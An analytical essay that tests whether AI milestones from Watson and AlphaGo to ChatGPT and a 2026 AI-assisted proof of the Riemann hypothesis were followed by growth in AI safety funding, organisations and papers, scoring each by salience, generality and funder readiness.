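Spending doubled in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but it had nearly doubled the year before as well. Farquhar dates the start of the growth to the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, and attributes much of the 2016 rise to research grants from the Future of Life Institute. The institute awarded those grants, which totaled about $7 million and came mostly from Musk's gift, in the summer of 2015, before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. Universities take months to pass money on, so Farquhar assumes that the grantees spent nothing in 2015 and 37% in 2016. That is $2.6 million, or about four fifths of the year's increase. Without it, spending would have risen only from $3.3 million to about $4.0 million.

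Company hiring accounts for part of the remainder. DeepMind had three or four safety researchers by the end of 2016, most of whom had just arrived. If AlphaGo's success prompted DeepMind to hire them, this is the closest thing to a direct response in the figures. But several key researchers moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from MIRI and Oxford. Farquhar roughly estimates that a company researcher costs $300,000 a year, far more than a researcher at a charity, so these moves raised total spending even though nobody had joined the field.

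The six safety organisations listed as new in 2016 are hardly better evidence of a response. Like OpenAI, the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge had been announced by December 2015. Two entries are the research groups of Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger, who were still doctoral students in 2016. Truthful AI opened years later. Only the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley clearly started after the match.

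AlphaGo changed some people's minds, including gwern's and that of the reader who had long treated a win at Go as a sign of the end. But no one can distinguish any effect this had on spending from the boom already under way.

### Why Go alarmed people whom chess had not

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, examined about 200 million positions a second and judged them by rules that its programmers had written. That approach failed at Go, which offers about 250 legal moves a turn against chess's 35, and whose best players find it hard to say why a position is good. AlphaGo learned to judge positions instead:

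1. A neural network learned to predict strong players' moves from 160,000 recorded games.
2. It improved by playing more than a million games against versions of itself.
3. A separate network learned to estimate, from any position, who would win.
4. During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead along the moves the networks favoured.

On the day of the January announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo's result was a sign that little time remained, unlike Deep Blue's victory or robotic cars. He pointed out that the networks, without looking ahead at all, played as well as the best earlier Go programs, which simulated thousands of games. He thought the result was at least ten years ahead of the trend, and he had privately named such a jump as a warning sign beforehand. He concluded that human intelligence was probably less complicated than people supposed and that existing methods had begun to reach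 its foundations, though he didn't conclude that deep learning itself would lead to general AI. He expected the next sign to be a similar leap in writing computer programs.

Others disagreed within days. In the LessWrong discussion *AlphaGo* (2016), one reader objected that the same reasoning could have led people to conclude wrongly, when programs first beat chess professionals, that searching through combinations was the foundation of intelligence and only engineering remained. Another thought the result was no more informative than AlexNet's, since Go has clear rules and a program can produce its own practice games. On the other side, someone argued that the brain uses much the same circuitry for vision as for everything else, so a method that had mastered vision and then Go was likely to master other tasks too.

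The sceptic who raised the chess comparison also listed what neural networks could not yet do, starting with learning a task from a single example. The list was fair in 2016, but four years later GPT-3 became famous for picking up new tasks from a handful of examples in its prompt. AlphaGo was probably narrow, as the sceptic said, but Yudkowsky was right about where the methods were heading.

### A trillion won for capability

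Governments reacted to AlphaGo faster than safety donors did. CSET's *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* reports that two days after the match, the South Korean government announced plans to invest 1 trillion won ($863 million) in AI. President Park Geun-hye credited the "AlphaGo shock" with convincing the country of AI's importance before it was too late. Over the programme's five years, the investment came to about $173 million a year, 26 times Farquhar's estimate of worldwide spending on AI safety in 2016.

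Officials could not have planned such a programme in two days, so they must have had most of it ready and used the match as an occasion to announce it, which broadly fits Kingdon's model. China published a national AI plan in July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat its best player, Ke Jie. The plan's best-known figure, an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, is a target for companies' output, so it gives little indication of how much the state spent or how much of that spending AlphaGo caused.

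South Korea's reaction shows that AlphaGo was not too obscure or specialised to move large sums. Its government saw AlphaGo as a sign of general technological power and tried to acquire that power. Safety donors could have seen it the same way, but there were only a few of them, they had a hundredth of the money, and they were already increasing their spending each year.

### GPT-3 and the founders of 2021

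GPT-3 is a neural network with 175 billion weights that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text, most of it from the internet. It could also translate, answer quiz questions and write simple programs to some degree, though nobody had trained it to do so. It differed from its predecessor, GPT-2, mainly in size, so it looked like evidence that simply building bigger networks would produce more general ability.

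The number of new safety organisations rose from five in 2020 to 16 in 2022. One of the five, EleutherAI, was a direct response to GPT-3. Volunteers started it in July 2020 to reproduce the model and publish its weights, and some of them later founded Conjecture, a safety company among the 16.

Anthropic is the largest of the 2021 entries, and several of its founders had helped to build GPT-3. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he joined the AI field in 2014, because the progress he saw persuaded him that AI would speed up medical research, and that he was working on its risks by 2016. Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, had also worked on safety at OpenAI for years. GPT-3 may have convinced such people that safety had become urgent, or that they needed a laboratory of their own, but they were already working on safety before it.

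Funding is a competing explanation for the growth in AI safety work after GPT-3, and the cryptocurrency gains of 2021 were only part of that funding. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried opened the FTX Future Fund, which promised more than $100 million to causes including AI safety before his exchange collapsed that November. Founders need funding as well as a reason to start an organization, and grants would have been easier to get in 2021 and 2022 even if OpenAI had never released GPT-3.

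### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users within five days. Nearly all of the 16 safety organisations that opened in 2022 did so before the release. Another 16 opened in 2023 and 25 in 2024. By the rule for small counts, the rise from 16 to 25 is 1.4 standard deviations, which is too small to stand out from chance variation. Judged by new organisations alone, ChatGPT would count as a milestone without visible growth in safety work.

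The collapse of Bankman-Fried's fund three weeks before ChatGPT's release may have held the number down. The kind of organisation also changed, as the British and American governments both set up AI safety institutes in 2023. According to the list, the two had about 85 staff in 2025. The European AI Office has another 50, but it enforces a law that the European Commission proposed in 2021, so ChatGPT deserves credit only for the law's rules on general-purpose models, which legislators added later.

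The growth in conference papers is too large to be chance, and most of it came from outside the established field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The essay *Diary of a Doomer*, whose writer spent more than a decade arguing with colleagues about AI risk, attributes such growth to alignment methods turning out to be useful for language models, and gives little weight to curiosity or fear of catastrophe. ChatGPT's history fits this explanation, since OpenAI trained it partly on human ratings of its answers, a technique that Christiano and other safety researchers had developed some years earlier.

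If the essay is right, the counts after ChatGPT overstate the growth of safety work as defined here, since a program that classifies papers by their abstracts can't distinguish work meant to prevent a disaster from work meant to sell a better chatbot. The kind of task an AI system performs would also matter in a second way, because researchers who study how AI systems deceive or refuse can spend years on a language model but have little to study in a Go program.

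There is little direct evidence on why people joined the field. A comment under *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* describes a survey that asked 70 people which arguments for AI risk they found convincing, or "what converted you". This doesn't show which event made them listen, and they may not know that themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, is more relevant to whether a milestone's domain mattered. Many interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be a scaled-up language model with some additions, though a few thought it would take larger breakthroughs. By then, most people in the field had reason to treat progress in language as progress towards general AI, which almost nobody said of *StarCraft II*.

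People also disagree about when the alarm went off. One person in an online discussion said it went off in a DeepMind building in 2017, or perhaps at OpenAI in 2020, and was now ringing all over Microsoft. Another predicted a bubble and no general AI within ten years, and still stood by that forecast two and a half years later.

### Three pairs

Watson and AlphaGo were both televised contests, five years apart, in which a famous company's machine beat a famous human. Both had huge audiences, so salience can't explain a difference between them. Funders were much readier in 2016 than in 2011, and safety work did rise after AlphaGo. But most of that increase had already been funded, so timing can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect, because Watson's engineers built it for one quiz, while AlphaGo learned by a method that others could use elsewhere.

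AlphaStar and GPT-3 are better matched in time. GPT-3 appeared 16 months after AlphaStar's first broadcast and seven months after AlphaStar reached the top league, and the same funders were active throughout. The two systems differ in domain, a game versus language, and in how people wrote about them. LessWrong readers disputed whether AlphaStar could reason, but adamShimi took GPT-3's danger for granted. The growth in new organisations came after GPT-3, which favours the domain explanation.

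The rise in new safety organisations also came after AlphaStar. The list has three for 2019 and 11 for 2021, an increase of 2.1 standard deviations, and two years is a reasonable delay for either system. The same numbers could therefore be used to argue that AlphaStar frightened people into founding safety groups.

AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3 came out within six months of each other, so comparing them largely controls for timing. AlphaFold 2 arguably got the bigger headlines at first, and it solved a problem of obvious importance. Yearly counts can't show which of the two the 2021 growth in safety work followed, but the new groups' choice of research offers some evidence. Redwood Research, for example, spent its first large project trying to stop a language model from writing scenes in which someone gets hurt, and nobody on the 2021 list worked on proteins. However, a founder alarmed by AlphaFold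 2 would probably also have studied language models, since they were the best available subject, so these choices are only weak evidence of what had alarmed the founders.

### Scoring the milestones

The table scores each system by three rules, which try to avoid judgements about how impressive a result was.

- Salience is "yes" if more than a million people watched the result or used the system within two months.
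- Domain is "yes" if one trained system could do many kinds of task without further training.
- Timing is "yes" if a funder with paid staff was already making grants for AI safety.

A question mark means that a reasonable person could score the case the other way.

| Milestone | Salience | Domain | Timing | Did safety work grow faster afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson, 2011 | Yes | No | No | No |
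| AlexNet, 2012 | No | No? | No | No |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Yes | No? | Yes | No, it kept its pace |
| OpenAI Five, 2018–2019 | Yes? | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaFold, 2018 | No | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaStar, 2019 | No? | No | Yes | No? |
| GPT-3, 2020 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes? |
| AlphaFold, 2020 | No? | No | Yes | No? |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column attributes the growth of 2021 and 2022 to GPT-3 and not to AlphaStar or AlphaFold 2, and that choice already favours the domain explanation.

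Of salience, timing and domain, only domain fits every row of the table by itself. Watson and AlphaGo had enormous audiences, but no burst of safety work followed. Safety work did grow after GPT-3, even though OpenAI gave access only to people on a waiting list. If timing alone were the explanation, safety work would have grown after every milestone from 2016 onwards, but it did not visibly grow after AlphaGo, the game victories or either AlphaFold.

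Four explanations fit all nine cases, including "domain alone" and "domain and timing together", so a perfect fit does not show which one is right. Three yes-or-no scores can combine in eight ways, and a full explanation has to say for each combination whether safety work would grow, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible explanations. The nine cases cover six of the eight combinations, which leaves four explanations. These four differ only on the other two combinations, in which a general system appears while nobody is ready to respond. Telling them apart would have required a case like GPT-3 appearing in 2011.

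AlexNet is almost an example of a general milestone that was not followed by visible growth in safety work. The trained network only classified photographs, but its method worked in vision, speech and chemistry. Scoring the method instead of the trained network would change AlexNet's domain to "yes", and domain alone would then no longer explain which milestones were followed by growth in safety work. Domain and timing together still would.

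Changing AlphaGo's score is a bigger problem for the explanation. If Yudkowsky was right in 2016 that the result bore on general AI, AlphaGo has the same three scores as ChatGPT but a different outcome, so these scores alone cannot explain both. One would have to argue that AlphaGo's effect was hidden because it sustained a boom that would otherwise have slowed, or add another factor. The obvious candidate is that people could use ChatGPT themselves but could only watch AlphaGo.

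The GPT-3 row matters most. If cryptocurrency money, not GPT-3, produced the new organisations of 2021 and 2022, then ChatGPT is the only milestone with a response, and no single factor explains the pattern. Salience and domain together would explain it, with or without timing. The case for domain as the leading explanation therefore depends largely on a rise from five new organisations to 16, which happened during two years of unusually easy money and is counted from a list compiled in 2025.

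### Cases chosen with the answer known

The table includes these milestones because of what was already known to have followed them. Watson and AlphaStar were used as examples of no visible response, and ChatGPT as the example of a response. Other results had an equal claim to inclusion. The poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals in January 2017, when safety work already had both funders and arguments behind it, and image generators reached a mass public in the summer of 2022. A proper test would take every result from 2010 to 2022 that some contemporary review of AI considered important, have people score the results without knowing the funding figures, and only then look at the funding.

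The scoring rules have the same weakness, because whoever wrote the rule for domain knew that language models had turned out to matter. In 2016, a careful observer might instead have scored systems on whether they could plan, and put AlphaGo above a program that predicts the next word. Domain's match with the two cases that had growth is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, even though a factor that scored "yes" for two of nine cases at random would match them only once in 36 tries.

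The timing and domain explanations are hard to separate, because funding for safety work grew through most of the decade while AI systems became more general. The cases also influenced one another. Some of the people who responded to ChatGPT were already worried about AI after AlphaGo or GPT-3, and organisations founded after one milestone could respond to the next. The nine rows are therefore weaker evidence than nine independent cases would be.

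### A test from mathematics

Nobody could have picked the recent results in mathematics for their consequences. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, a language model from OpenAI settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar prize, and in October it released 706 significant results at once.

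On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the next day independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers.

Few people expected the proof so soon. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Metaculus forecasters still expected a proof in the 2040s in July, and around 2035 just before the announcement, though some of those forecasts were probably stale. An unexpected milestone can change a funder's estimate much more than an expected one, so on that ground the proof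 ought to matter more than AlphaStar did.

Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which is below weapons grade but made on a production line that could go further. He thinks the method should extend to any task whose success can be definitively tested, including building better AI. Williams gives equal space to the possibility that the ability behind the proof doesn't reach far beyond mathematics and programming, and that the same models would still struggle to plan a wedding. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which commentators first took for a mistake and later admired. The current disagreement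 is almost the same as the earlier one about Go, but it concerns a much more general system.

Prominent people in the industry spoke up within two days. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over AI that improves itself without constraint (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He urged companies to leave their default path within the next year. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

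Pachocki would define the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. He expects new and unpredictable abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. At 0.7 the perplexity is e^0.7 ≈ 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models have the same total uncertainty about a word, 0.9, but one company splits it into 1.2 tokens on average and the other into 1.5. Their log-perplexities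 are 0.75 and 0.60, so only the second is below 0.7. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing down, partly because companies could game it.

Watson got no such response, but the dates are a reason for caution about crediting this one to the proof. In September, two months before the proof, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had already called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities, citing how fast the technology had advanced since the summer. Pachocki's post links to that essay and says that publishing OpenAI's internal measurements "took some consideration", according to the passages in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Two days would have been very little time for that consideration. The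 Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that industry analysts suspect the companies want to get ahead of regulation after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections and to check Anthropic's momentum. Both motives could be present, and a limit would slow AI down whatever the reason. But a promise not to train something would not appear in any count of safety budgets, staff or papers.

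Mathematicians had begun to react before the proof. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a LessWrong post by a mathematician, describes senior researchers leaving for AI companies, some without having thought about existential risk for five minutes. Mathematicians mostly fear for their jobs. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, went to OpenAI to work on safety, and another mathematician has started a public collection of open problems in AI safety. The mathematician who wrote the post had persuaded about 20 colleagues, in private conversation, to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 5%.

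In 2013 MIRI wanted mathematicians but could attract very few. Thirteen years later a great many were looking for something to do, but a commenter recalled that MIRI had by then mostly given up on its technical programme. Others named a few places that could use mathematicians, including the Alignment Research Center, though one participant thought many of the remaining problems were too vague or too hard to make progress on. The author hoped, more modestly, to persuade colleagues not to help build more powerful systems. As after AlexNet, the companies had more jobs to offer than the safety field did.

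Researchers submitted most of the conference papers counted for 2026 between September 2025 and January 2026, just after the Olympiad result, so these papers allow a rough check of its effect. Safety's share of accepted papers rose by 2.3 percentage points that year, to 8.3%, after rising 1.9 points the year before. Growth continued with no visible break, but the field is expanding so quickly that only a very large reaction to a single contest would stand out.

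The Riemann proof will be hard to interpret for a different reason. Claude is a general system and funders are in place, so all four explanations consistent with the table predict that safety work will grow. Growth would therefore not help distinguish between them, while a lack of growth would count against all four. The evidence will also come slowly, because papers begun now will reach conferences from the middle of 2027, and American charities that use the calendar year can wait until November 2027 to file their accounts for 2026.
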